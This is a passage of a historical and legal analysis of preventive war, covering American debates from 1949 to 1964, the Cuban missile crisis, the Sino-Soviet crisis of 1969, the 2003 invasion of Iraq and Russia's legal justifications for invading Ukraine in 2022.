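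In May 1949 a committee of officers from all three services, led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon, reported on what the planned atomic offensive would achieve. They expected it to cause six to eight million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe, and they thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. So even before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, the United States had to fear retaliation against its allies, if not its own cities.

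Most of the early opposition to preventive war must have rested on something other than doubts about the bombers, because the size of the atomic stockpile was so secret that most opponents did not know how small it was. President Truman did not receive a formal briefing on it until April 1947, and the number shocked him. The Air Force generals who argued most loudly for striking were among the few who knew.

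### NSC 68 and the Korean War

The Soviet test led Truman to order a review of American strategy. Officials from the State and Defense Departments completed the resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68*, in April 1950. *NSC 68* recommended a large military build-up. It also considered war as a separate course of action and gave reasons for rejecting it.

Supporters of a preventive war argued that the free countries would probably never mobilise their resources against Soviet expansion except under the pressure of war. NSC 68 called this a powerful argument in the light of history, but estimated that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. A long war would then destroy much of what the United States was trying to protect in Western Europe.

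Apart from the military problem, NSC 68 argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, who would probably support the war effort but would find the responsibility "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just or that the United States had exhausted the chances of a peaceful settlement, which would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. NSC 68 concluded that these considerations ruled out an attack unless it was demonstrably a counter-attack to a blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered".

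That exception resembles the standard Webster set in the *Caroline* affair, but the drafters cited no law for it. They mentioned the UN Charter when they discussed what terms to offer Moscow in negotiations, but not in their argument against war. They also had a reason to make that argument sound conclusive. They were trying to persuade a cost-conscious president to pay for rearmament, and a short war might have looked cheaper.

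North Korea invaded the South two months later, and the proposals resumed. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, told a crowd in Boston that Americans should become the first "aggressor for peace". Truman rebuked him. The Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson, the head of its university, for telling a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bomb sites in a week. When China entered the war in November, the director of the CIA asked his colleagues how long the United States would fight on the periphery before attacking "the problem at its heart, namely Moscow". Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, sent Truman a plan that included the possible atomic bombardment of the Soviet Union, which Truman called "Top Secret malarky". But Truman's private diary shows that he thought about ending the Korean War by giving Stalin a nuclear ultimatum.

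### Eisenhower, 1953–1956

By the time Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, an American attack looked much more feasible. The United States had around a thousand atomic bombs by that summer and about twice as many by 1955, when estimates of the Soviet arsenal ranged from 190 to 426. But the Soviet Union tested a far more powerful type of weapon in August 1953, and American planners could see that their advantage would not last. The title of Marc Trachtenberg's 1988 study of these years, *A "Wasting Asset"*, refers to the fear of losing that advantage.

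In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of an endless arms race might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, its leaders would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs briefed him on a paper that recommended considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet Union could seriously threaten American cities. A month later, when Dulles warned that American alliances might break up, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the United States should now "get ready to fight the Soviet Union". He added that he had raised the question before and had never meant it facetiously.

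On 6 January 1955, Eisenhower approved a policy statement that rejected preventive war and any acts meant to provoke war.

The documents offer several explanations for why the United States did not strike first. Eisenhower doubted that it could occupy the Soviet Union after defeating it, and once said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. Dulles feared losing the allies. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, called the study group's proposal contrary to every principle on which the nation stood. Voters seem to have agreed with him. In a Gallup poll of September 1954, 75 per cent opposed attacking Russia while the United States still had the advantage, and fewer than 14 per cent favoured it.

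Doubts about military success were another reason for rejecting preventive war, but the most pessimistic study of the period came too late to have caused President Eisenhower's decision, though it may have confirmed it. The study estimated that an atomic offensive would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc without giving a high assurance of eliminating Soviet atomic forces. Eisenhower's advisers received it in February 1955, a month after he had rejected preventive war.

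RAND concludes that moral objection was the main obstacle for both presidents and that Eisenhower almost certainly never came close to choosing preventive war. Scott Silverstone, in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), likewise argued that a widely shared belief that such wars were wrong ruled them out. Trachtenberg took the private discussions more seriously and thought concern about the shifting balance influenced American policy well beyond the small circle that advocated war. Eisenhower's question to the council suggests that the moral rule was less settled than Silverstone thought. But the rule probably still mattered to him, since he raised the question several times at the height of American superiority and never acted on it.

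Neither president gave up preemption. Eisenhower told the Joint Chiefs in March 1956 that in a general war he would launch the bombers as soon as he learned that Russian troops were moving, and ask Congress for a declaration of war at the same time. Two months earlier he had written in his diary that a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would go against American traditions, even if the United States had a month's warning of a Soviet attack. The legal obstacle he had in mind was constitutional, since such an attack seemed impossible to him unless Congress voted for war in a secret session.

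### Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet troops were preparing nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. President Kennedy saw the pictures two days later and gathered a group of advisers, later known as the ExComm, who at first leaned towards bombing the sites. They had no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to fire. The danger was that the missiles would improve the Soviet position from then on, so an air strike to remove them would have been a preventive attack.

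The strike was worth attempting only if it destroyed every missile, because a single surviving missile could destroy an American city. RAND points out that the advisers had debated the strike for some time before they asked how well it would work. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the attack, told Kennedy that at best it would destroy about 90 per cent of the missiles the Americans had located. Kennedy also expected the Soviet Union to respond to an attack on its troops somewhere else, most likely in Berlin.

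Some advisers objected on moral grounds. George Ball of the State Department and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor. The tapes and minutes confirm that they made this argument, but it is hard to tell how many people it persuaded because the military case for the strike was weakening at the same time.

The president chose a naval blockade and announced it on 22 October. The government called it a "quarantine" because a blockade was traditionally an act of war. It covered only offensive weapons, so ships carrying food and fuel could pass.

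The administration's lawyers had to reconcile the 1962 quarantine of Cuba with the UN Charter. Stopping another country's ships at gunpoint is a use of force, or at least a threat of it. Article 51 permits self-defence against an armed attack, but nobody had attacked the United States. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, later explained that stretching "armed attack" to cover a threatening deployment would have made the whole effort at legal justification look trivial. It would also have set an awkward precedent, because the United States had its own nuclear missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union.

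The American lawyers relied instead on the Organization of American States (OAS). Under the Rio Treaty of 1947, its members could recommend collective measures, including armed force, against a danger to the region's peace that fell short of an armed attack. The UN Charter lets regional bodies such as the OAS deal with such matters, but Article 53 forbids them to take "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorization, which the Soviet Union would have vetoed. The lawyers argued that the quarantine was not enforcement action because the OAS had only recommended it, and that the Council's failure to object could count as authorization.

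The argument was ingenious but not strong, because a recommended blockade stops ships just as an ordered one does, and the Council's silence proves little when the United States could have vetoed any objection. The OAS vote was more useful politically. On 23 October nineteen members voted in favour and none against. Uruguay, whose delegate had been waiting for instructions, added its vote the next day.

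In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1974), Chayes argued that law influenced the administration's choice among the options as well as justifying it afterwards. In his account, the need for an OAS vote pushed the administration towards a measure that other governments could support. Mykhailo Soldatenko disagrees in *International Law in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare. He accepts that law was important for justifying the blockade but argues that it did not meaningfully constrain Kennedy.

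Soldatenko is more persuasive on the main question. Kennedy announced the quarantine before the OAS had met, and American forces kept preparing an air strike and an invasion in case it failed. Government lawyers could probably have defended the strike and the invasion too. Norbert Schlei of the Justice Department had advised in August that international law would allow fairly extreme measures, including force, to keep Cuba from becoming a Soviet missile base. Even without the Charter, doubts about the strike and fear of a Soviet response would have favoured the blockade.

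Chayes's case is stronger on the form of the American action. Kennedy waited for the OAS vote before signing the order, and the quarantine was narrower than a full blockade. Both were real concessions to legal opinion, or to the foreign governments that cared about it. In making this case, Chayes was also defending the usefulness of his own office. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for the air strike, told a meeting of international lawyers in 1963 that the survival of states "is not a matter of law".

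The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw the missiles in Turkey. Americans learned decades later that the Soviet force in Cuba had about 42,000 troops, several times their estimate, and had brought tactical nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has thought dominance achievable or safe. The crisis is good evidence for this claim, because Kennedy had far more long-range nuclear weapons than Khrushchev but still doubted that he could remove a few dozen missiles from a neighbouring island at a tolerable risk.

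### China's bomb, 1963–1964

China was a more tempting target than the Soviet Union because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Kennedy feared that China would be harder to deter. He told a French minister that the Chinese would be prepared to sacrifice hundreds of millions of their people for Mao Zedong's policies. In January 1963, he told the National Security Council that China would be America's main antagonist by the late 1960s.

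The Soviet Union had stopped helping the Chinese nuclear programme in 1959 and was quarrelling openly with Mao, so Kennedy hoped to find a partner in Moscow. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman there to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. After Khrushchev told Harriman that he was not particularly worried about a Chinese bomb, Kennedy cabled Harriman to press Khrushchev in private on whether he would "take Soviet action or accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development.

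Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) describes him as willing to consider force, a view Gordon Chang had also taken in the 1980s. Lawrence Freedman thought Kennedy had nothing so specific in mind. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, claimed in 1988 that the discussions had been talk, "not serious planning or real intent".

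Some of the most vivid evidence for a plan to strike China's nuclear plants comes from one man, William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency. In 1964 he recalled Kennedy musing that "an anonymous airplane" might take out the plants. In June 1963, according to another official's diary, as quoted by Gizmodo, Foster himself had said that the two superpowers could handle China "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that government editors cut the remark from the published record.

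Bundy's account does not fit the documents, however, which show that officials planned for an attack, even if nobody had decided to carry it out. On 31 July 1963, after Harriman had finished his talks, a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese plants with conventional weapons. The Chiefs replied in December that such an attack was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons for it. The National Security Archive (2001), a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, reports that American officials also discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. Burr and Richelson add that the options included a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

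When Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, he was approving further study. The note, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, reads like support for bombing without the context that RAND gives. A member of Bundy's staff had complained that a State Department planner was "poking around in the pre-emptive action field" and asked whether they wanted that.

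The case against a strike came mainly from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. His study of October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, accepted that a bomb would have "direct military value" in helping China deter an attack on its territory. But he did not think it would let China dominate Asia, because the United States could do much more damage to China than China could do in return. He saw no need to change American policy and expected the military problems to remain border wars and communist insurgencies, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). That title overstates the effect of one study, though the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, received the study favourably.

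In April 1964 Johnson added that the United States could not be sure it had found all the production sites, so even a successful attack might not keep China from building a bomb within a few years. American analysts had assumed since 1960 that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had done. China instead used highly enriched uranium, which it produced by a different process in different plants, and the Americans discovered this only after the test. A strike on the presumed plutonium programme could therefore have hit the wrong plants.

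The argument resumed in September, when a Chinese nuclear test looked imminent. Henry Rowen, at the Pentagon, proposed a conventional attack on two key installations to set China back by two to five years. He pointed out that the Soviet arsenal had also started small and had come to dominate American policy within fifteen years. Others worried that if the United States bombed Chinese plants, Egypt might feel free to bomb Israel's. Johnson thought a single attack would not be enough.

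Rusk, Bundy, the defence secretary and the director of the CIA decided on 15 September that they did not favour an "unprovoked unilateral" attack, but that joint action with the Soviet Union was still worth exploring. President Johnson agreed. Ten days later, over lunch, Bundy offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, private talks about the problem. Dobrynin seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested a bomb on 16 October.

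The main objections to a strike in the documents are doubt that it would work, incomplete intelligence, and the political damage of acting without Moscow. Burr and Richelson also mention that the administration wanted to avoid a confrontation before the presidential election in November. Moral objections appear much less often than in the debates of the early 1950s. Law comes up mostly as a political concern, since an attack without a treaty or a UN mandate would have alienated allies. The United States might well have gone further if Khrushchev had agreed, although a joint attack would still have been unlawful under the UN Charter.

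The journalist John Newhouse later judged that American officials had exaggerated the Chinese programme's size, political effect and aggressive purpose. The National Security Archive's *Anticipatory Action Pending Chinese Communist Demonstration of Nuclear Capability* quotes his verdict but makes an exception for the programme's effect on India and Pakistan. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, though RAND doubts that bombing China would have been the prudent way to prevent that.

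### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union appeared to be the one considering an attack on China's nuclear installations. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River that the Soviet Union called Damansky. After another clash on the border of Xinjiang in August, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed the installations. The director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had sounded out other communist governments as well. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that an attack was possible.

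By 1969 China had exploded a hydrogen bomb but had few means of delivering one. Its growing arsenal gave the Soviet Union a motive for a preventive strike, and the border fighting gave it a possible pretext. Louis suggested another pretext, the doctrine that the Soviet leadership had used to justify invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. The doctrine claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries, and Louis saw no reason why it should not cover China. There is little sign in this episode that the Soviet government felt it needed to justify a strike under Article 51.

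President Nixon told his National Security Council in August that it would be against American interests for the Soviet Union to crush China. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said publicly that the United States would not exploit the Sino-Soviet quarrel but would be deeply concerned if it grew into a massive breach of the peace. He made no threat, but Soviet leaders now knew that they could not count on American approval for the kind of attack that Bundy had wanted to discuss with Dobrynin.

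Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union meant to strike. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had favoured a large nuclear attack on China and that other officers had opposed him. Michael Gerson, in a 2010 study of the crisis, argued that the threats were meant chiefly to force China to negotiate. The Soviet moves fit that reading better, because a government planning a surprise attack has little reason to reveal it at lunches and in newspapers. But a government can prepare an attack and also use the preparations as a threat. Historians also lack a full record of the Soviet deliberations, whereas they have one for much of the American debate of 1964.

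Historians must therefore largely infer why the Soviet Union held back. A strike might have missed some of China's weapons, and even one that destroyed them all would have left the Soviet Union at war with the world's most populous country along a border of several thousand kilometres. American disapproval was probably another deterrent. There is little evidence of moral or legal objections in Moscow.

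The Soviet threats helped bring China into negotiations. Premier Alexei Kosygin met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September 1969, and border talks began on 20 October. But the danger also led Mao's government to move senior leaders out of the capital that month and to begin looking for a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972.

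## The United States and the invasion of Iraq in 2003

In 1964 the Johnson administration decided against bombing China's nuclear plants, partly because it was not sure where they all were. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to rid it of weapons of mass destruction, which it turned out not to have. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, had made American leaders much less willing to live with uncertain dangers. A year after the attacks, President George W. Bush set out a doctrine on when the United States would strike first.

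### The strategy of September 2002

Bush sent the new National Security Strategy to Congress on 20 September 2002. PBS (2002) reported the same day that the doctrine would support the administration's campaign for possible military action to remove Saddam Hussein.

The White House made its argument for striking first in the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. It argued that deterrence worked during the Cold War because Soviet leaders were cautious and both sides treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. It expected deterrence to work less well against "rogue states", whose leaders took more risks and saw such weapons as tools for intimidating their neighbours. It expected the old methods of deterrence to fail against terrorists, who were willing to die and had no country to retaliate against.

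The White House argued that international law had long allowed states to act against an imminent attack, and that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces as evidence of one. But the new enemies, it said, would use weapons that they could hide, deliver covertly and use without warning, so a government that waited for troop movements might see nothing before the attack. It concluded that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat", and that the greater the danger, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

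The White House called this preemption. RAND points out that scholars had long used the word more narrowly, and much of what the White House described was prevention. The White House worried, among other things, that a rogue state with nuclear weapons could blackmail the United States into leaving that state's neighbours undefended. This is a fear of having to bargain from a weaker position later, as in Fearon's model of preventive war.

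The best argument for the doctrine is that waiting is also risky. If defenders get no warning, a strict rule of imminence lets the attacker strike first, which could kill hundreds of thousands of people if the weapon is nuclear or biological. The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* added that a credible American threat might deter governments from seeking such weapons or working with terrorists.

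However, the White House wrote about uncertainty over when and where an enemy would attack. With Iraq, it was unsure whether the enemy would attack at all, which is a very different problem. Suppose a government sees a 5 per cent chance that a hostile state will one day help terrorists to kill a million people, and expects that a war to prevent this would kill 20,000. Waiting would then lead to 50,000 deaths on average, so the war looks justified. If the real chance is 1 per cent, waiting would lead to 10,000 deaths on average, and the war would kill twice as many people as it would save. Probably no intelligence service could reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

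The argument that deterrence would fail was also much stronger for terrorists than for states. Saddam had a country and a regime to lose. He had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, who could not retaliate in kind, but he did not use them against the American-led coalition in 1991.

The White House set some limits. It said other nations should not use preemption as a pretext for aggression, and promised better intelligence and measured force. But it did not say how much evidence a government would need before striking.

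### Reviving a resolution from 1990

The United States and Britain did not rely on the new doctrine in their legal justification for the invasion. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, rejected it in his secret advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair, *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March* (Goldsmith, 2003). He accepted that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack, and that imminence might mean something different where terrorists or nuclear weapons were involved. But he thought that some degree of imminence was essential, and that international law did not recognise a broader right to preempt future dangers.

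Both governments relied instead on the Security Council. Their case, known as the revival argument, had four steps:

- In resolution 678 of 1990, after Iraq had seized Kuwait, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to expel Iraq and restore peace and security in the area.
- In resolution 687 of 1991, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. On the British view, this suspended the authority to use force but did not end it.
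- A serious enough breach of the ceasefire terms could revive that authority. Britain had used the argument to justify attacks on Iraq in January 1993 and December 1998.
- In resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council unanimously found Iraq in "material breach", gave it a final opportunity to comply, and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not.

The United States and Britain disagreed about the third step. The American government held that whether a breach had occurred was an objective fact that any state could assess for itself. Britain held that only the Council could decide whether a breach was serious enough, and Goldsmith knew of no other state that shared the American view.

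Britain's case therefore depended on what the Council had decided in resolution 1441. The resolution provided that false statements in Iraq's weapons declaration and a failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach, after which the Council would meet to "consider" the situation. The United States read this to mean that the Council had already made the necessary finding and had committed only to discussing the situation. France and Russia had proposed wording that would have required a second decision, but failed to get it.

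Critics replied that the resolution also called for reports of a breach to go to the Council "for assessment", which would make little sense if the Council had nothing left to assess. Goldsmith recognised the strength of this argument. He wrote that, under the American reading, a war could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed it after the discussion. Many members had welcomed the absence of "automaticity" in the resolution, and Mexico and Ireland had said that force would need a further decision. Goldsmith thought the Americans were sincere when they told him that France had understood what it was voting for, but he had little hard evidence of France's understanding beyond a couple of telegrams.

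Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, advised Blair on 7 March 2003 that the safest legal course was to obtain a second Security Council resolution authorising force. He thought a "reasonable case" could be made for acting without one, but warned that a court might well disagree. That case would need hard evidence that Iraq was not complying, and the UN inspectors' views would be highly significant. He also advised that regime change could not be the objective of military action, though removing Saddam might be lawful if disarmament required it.

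This was not clear enough for the head of the armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, who wanted to know whether the war would be lawful. By 13 March Goldsmith had decided that the "better view" was that it would be. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), a seven-year official investigation led by the retired civil servant Sir John Chilcot, reports that Goldsmith's office asked Blair on 14 March to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". The letters did not mention the inspectors, and the Inquiry could not establish what specific grounds Blair had relied on.

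Britain had always maintained that the Council must decide whether a breach had occurred, but the prime minister made that decision himself. The Cabinet approved the war on 17 March without seeing the advice of 7 March or learning about the letters. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* found that ministers had not been misled, but should have been made aware of how uncertain the legal position was.

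By then Britain and the United States had stopped seeking a second resolution. Blair blamed France for threatening a veto, but he and his foreign secretary, Jack Straw, had concluded on 12 March that they had no chance of a majority. Goldsmith had already advised that states could not simply disregard a veto they thought unreasonable. When the Council debated Iraq on 19 March, most members, including France, Russia and China, still believed that Iraq could be disarmed peacefully. American air strikes began the next morning.

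Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned over the decision to go to war, as Geoffrey Bindman recounts in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*. MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003) carried an opinion by two barristers, Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy, that an attack without a new UN resolution would break international law. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, called the war illegal in 2004. The Iraq Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal.

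The objections to the revival argument are stronger than the argument itself. The Council had authorised the 1990 coalition to free Kuwait, and extending that permission to two states occupying Iraq twelve years later would require clear wording. Resolution 1441 is unlikely to provide it, because the drafters could not agree and the text was ambiguous as a result. Because the two governments relied on resolutions that concerned only Iraq, the war is weak evidence that states accept preventive self-defence. Russia has nonetheless pointed to Iraq when other states have accused it of breaking the Charter.

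### What the intelligence claimed

British officials had believed since 1991 that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for British ministers, judged that Iraq had kept up to 360 tonnes of chemical agents and a few long-range missiles, and might already have resumed making the nerve agent VX. The committee thought Iraq could not get a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective, and would need at least five years after they ended to produce the material for one. Most American intelligence agencies went further, judging in October 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

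The Iraq Inquiry found that Britain's focus on Iraq did not result from any sudden change in Iraq's capabilities or intentions. British officials considered Iran, North Korea and Libya more serious proliferation risks. When Straw saw a draft paper on all four countries in March 2002, he asked for Iraq to come first and complained that it did not quite show "why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq". Officials advised him that month that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent threat.

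In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. Blair wrote in the foreword that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry noted that this was his own belief, not the conclusion of the Joint Intelligence Committee. Blair's main reason for acting soon was that terrorists might obtain such weapons. The committee had found no credible evidence that Iraq had passed weapons technology to terrorists, and thought practical cooperation with al-Qaeda unlikely. It expected Iraq to mount a terrorist attack only if military action threatened the regime, so by this assessment an invasion would increase the risk of terrorism it was meant to reduce.

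After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons of mass destruction. It found no stockpiles, and its head, Charles Duelfer, reported in 2005 that the search had gone as far as feasible. Coalition forces recovered several hundred old chemical munitions, but these dated from before 1991 and were no longer usable. Saddam told his aides that Iraq had nothing left to hide, according to captured transcripts of his meetings.

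The best remaining argument for the war comes from the Survey Group's interviews. Former officials said that Saddam had kept his weapons scientists employed and meant to revive the programmes once outside pressure ended. Smuggling was already weakening the sanctions, so a preventive war might still have averted a real danger. But the United States and Britain could veto any formal end to the sanctions, and inspectors were back in Iraq. An intention to rebuild weapons some day is also a much weaker reason for war than the stockpiles Blair had described.

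Neither the Chilcot inquiry nor the American commission that reviewed the intelligence found that politicians had improperly dictated the assessments. Paul Pillar, a former CIA official, argued that such inquiries would catch only crude interference. In his account, analysts knew that war was coming and which conclusions would be welcome. Better intelligence might not have prevented the war. According to the Chilcot inquiry, Bush decided to pursue regime change at the end of 2001, and Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2006 that the United States would have invaded even if it had known that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

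### Acting on estimates

The error about Iraq began with a difference that earlier UN inspectors could not account for, between what Iraq seemed to have produced and what they could prove it had destroyed. British officials warned that the figures were extrapolations and that nobody knew exactly what had existed or what Iraq had already destroyed. Ministers still used the missing quantities to judge whether Iraq was complying, a test Iraq could not have passed if it had destroyed its weapons without keeping good records.

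The belief that Iraq was hiding weapons was also very hard to disprove. Any weapons inspectors found would confirm it, and finding none could mean that Iraq was hiding them well. A government that fears an imminent attack has a similar problem, but it can look for the troops, ships and aircraft that must move first. A government considering a preventive attack must estimate what a rival will be able to do in several years and whether it will want to. Monteiro's model of hidden weapons programmes predicts that such a government will sometimes attack a state that is not building weapons, as the United States did in 2003.

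Waiting would have improved the estimate. On 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no indication that Iraq had resumed nuclear activities. The other inspectors said that Iraqi cooperation was imperfect but improving, and Iraq was destroying missiles that broke the UN limits. France had envisaged another 120 days of inspections and was willing to accept fewer. Blair's supporters could reply, probably correctly, that Iraq was cooperating only because an army stood on its border. Even so, an Iraqi nuclear weapon was at least five years away, so better evidence would have been worth a delay of a few months.

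The Inquiry concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, so the war was "not a last resort". Chilcot said in his public statement that the government had presented the threat with "a certainty that was not justified". By the time British combat forces left in 2009, the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016).

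### The High-Level Panel and the 2005 summit

Annan feared that other governments would copy the American doctrine. He told the General Assembly in September 2003 that a right to act alone, without waiting for the Council, would be "a fundamental challenge" to the principles on which world peace had rested for 58 years. He also set up the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change. Panel member Gareth Evans explains in *When is it right to fight?* (2004) that one worry was that a state claiming to act preventively would remain the sole judge of whether the threat was real.

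The panel reported in December 2004. It accepted self-defence against imminent attacks, but said that a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council. If the Council refused, there would by definition be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, and the state could raise the matter again. The panel thought a unilateral right to preventive action too dangerous because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

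The panel's claim about time is less secure than it sounds, because the last chance to prevent a distant attack may pass within weeks, for instance if a state is about to move its weapons programme underground. The panel says the Council must act in such a case, but the Council may not agree. To help it decide, the panel proposed five criteria: how serious the threat is, whether the purpose is proper, whether force is the last resort, whether it is proportional, and whether it is likely to do more good than harm. A critic at the Hoover Institution objected that the panel seemed to assume that all right-thinking people would recognise the same threats as serious. The Council's members had disagreed in 2003 about how serious the threat from Iraq was.

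The weakness matters less for Iraq itself, where most of the Council wanted more inspections and turned out to be right. Despite its faults, the Council let sceptical governments examine the American and British evidence before the war.

Annan endorsed the panel's broad approach to collective security in March 2005, according to the United Nations. World leaders were more cautious when they met in New York that September. They adopted a text reaffirming that the Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats and that the Council had the authority to order coercive action. They did not adopt the panel's statement about imminent attacks, and they left Article 51 unchanged, so the older disagreements about its meaning continued.

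Some observers thought that the experience of Iraq would restrain Washington more than any text could. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) argued that the failure to find the weapons or secure the peace had nearly ruled out another war of this kind. But in March 2006 Bush issued an updated strategy that kept the claimed right to act preemptively. According to news reports summarised by EBSCO, it identified Iran as the principal threat to American security.

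## Russia and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022

By mid-February 2022, Russia had assembled about 130,000 troops along its border with Ukraine and in Belarus. Early on 24 February, Vladimir Putin announced a "special military operation" in a televised speech that cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Russian forces attacked from several directions, with some advancing on the capital, Kyiv.

The speech also served as Russia's legal case. To meet the duty to report self-defence to the Security Council, Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, sent the text of the speech with a two-sentence covering letter. In *Lettre datée du 24 février 2022, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Nebenzia, 2022), the French version of the letter, he invoked Article 51 and added no argument of his own.

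Putin combined several justifications for the invasion. In the translation published in MEMRI's *Putin's 'Special Operation' Makes It Clear That NATO, Rather Than Donetsk* (2022), he said that Russia was answering a call for help from Donetsk and Luhansk, stopping a genocide, and defending itself against NATO's expansion, which was "a matter of life and death" for the country. These claims depend on different facts, and some are easier to refute than others.

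### Donetsk and Luhansk

Separatists backed by Russia had held parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, the two eastern regions known together as Donbas, since 2014. On 21 February 2022 Putin recognised both as independent states. The Russian parliament ratified treaties of mutual assistance with them on 22 February, and on 24 February Putin cited their appeal for help. The recognition mattered because Article 51 lets a state defend another state that has suffered an armed attack, but does not let it join a rebellion against a foreign government.

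Roy Allison, a specialist in Russian foreign policy at Oxford, rejects this argument in *Russia's Case for War against Ukraine* (Allison, 2023). The two republics depended on Russia for their security and their economies, and held only about a third of the territory they claimed. Russia had sustained them with weapons and troops since 2014, and international law forbids other states to recognise entities created by unlawful force. Even if they had been states, Russia could have lawfully defended them only if Ukraine had attacked them first, and Allison finds no evidence for the sabotage that Russia alleged that February. Sabotage in Donbas could not have made it necessary to send armoured columns to Kyiv either.

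An article on the website E-International Relations adds that Article 51 refers to an attack on a UN member, and neither republic was one. This objection is weaker than the others, because South Korea was not a member in 1950 either, and few lawyers would deny that other states could lawfully defend it.

### The genocide claim

Putin accused Ukraine of genocide against the "millions of people" living in Donbas. Genocide means acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. From 2014 to the end of 2021, UN human rights monitors counted about 3,400 civilian deaths in the conflict, including those on both sides of the front line. Only 25 of those deaths were in 2021. The rate of civilian deaths had fallen, and nothing in the figures suggests an attempt to destroy a people.

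Even a real genocide would probably not have made the invasion lawful. Kattan (2022) points out on the legal website Jurist that protecting human rights is not widely recognised in international law as a ground for using force without the Security Council's approval. NATO members nevertheless relied on a humanitarian argument in 1999, when they bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians.

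Russia dropped its claim of genocide within two weeks of the invasion, at least in court. Ukraine had sued Russia at the International Court of Justice, arguing that it had used a false accusation of genocide as a pretext for war. Russia answered that the Court had no jurisdiction because the military operation was based on self-defence and had no link to the Genocide Convention.

### NATO and Russia's existence

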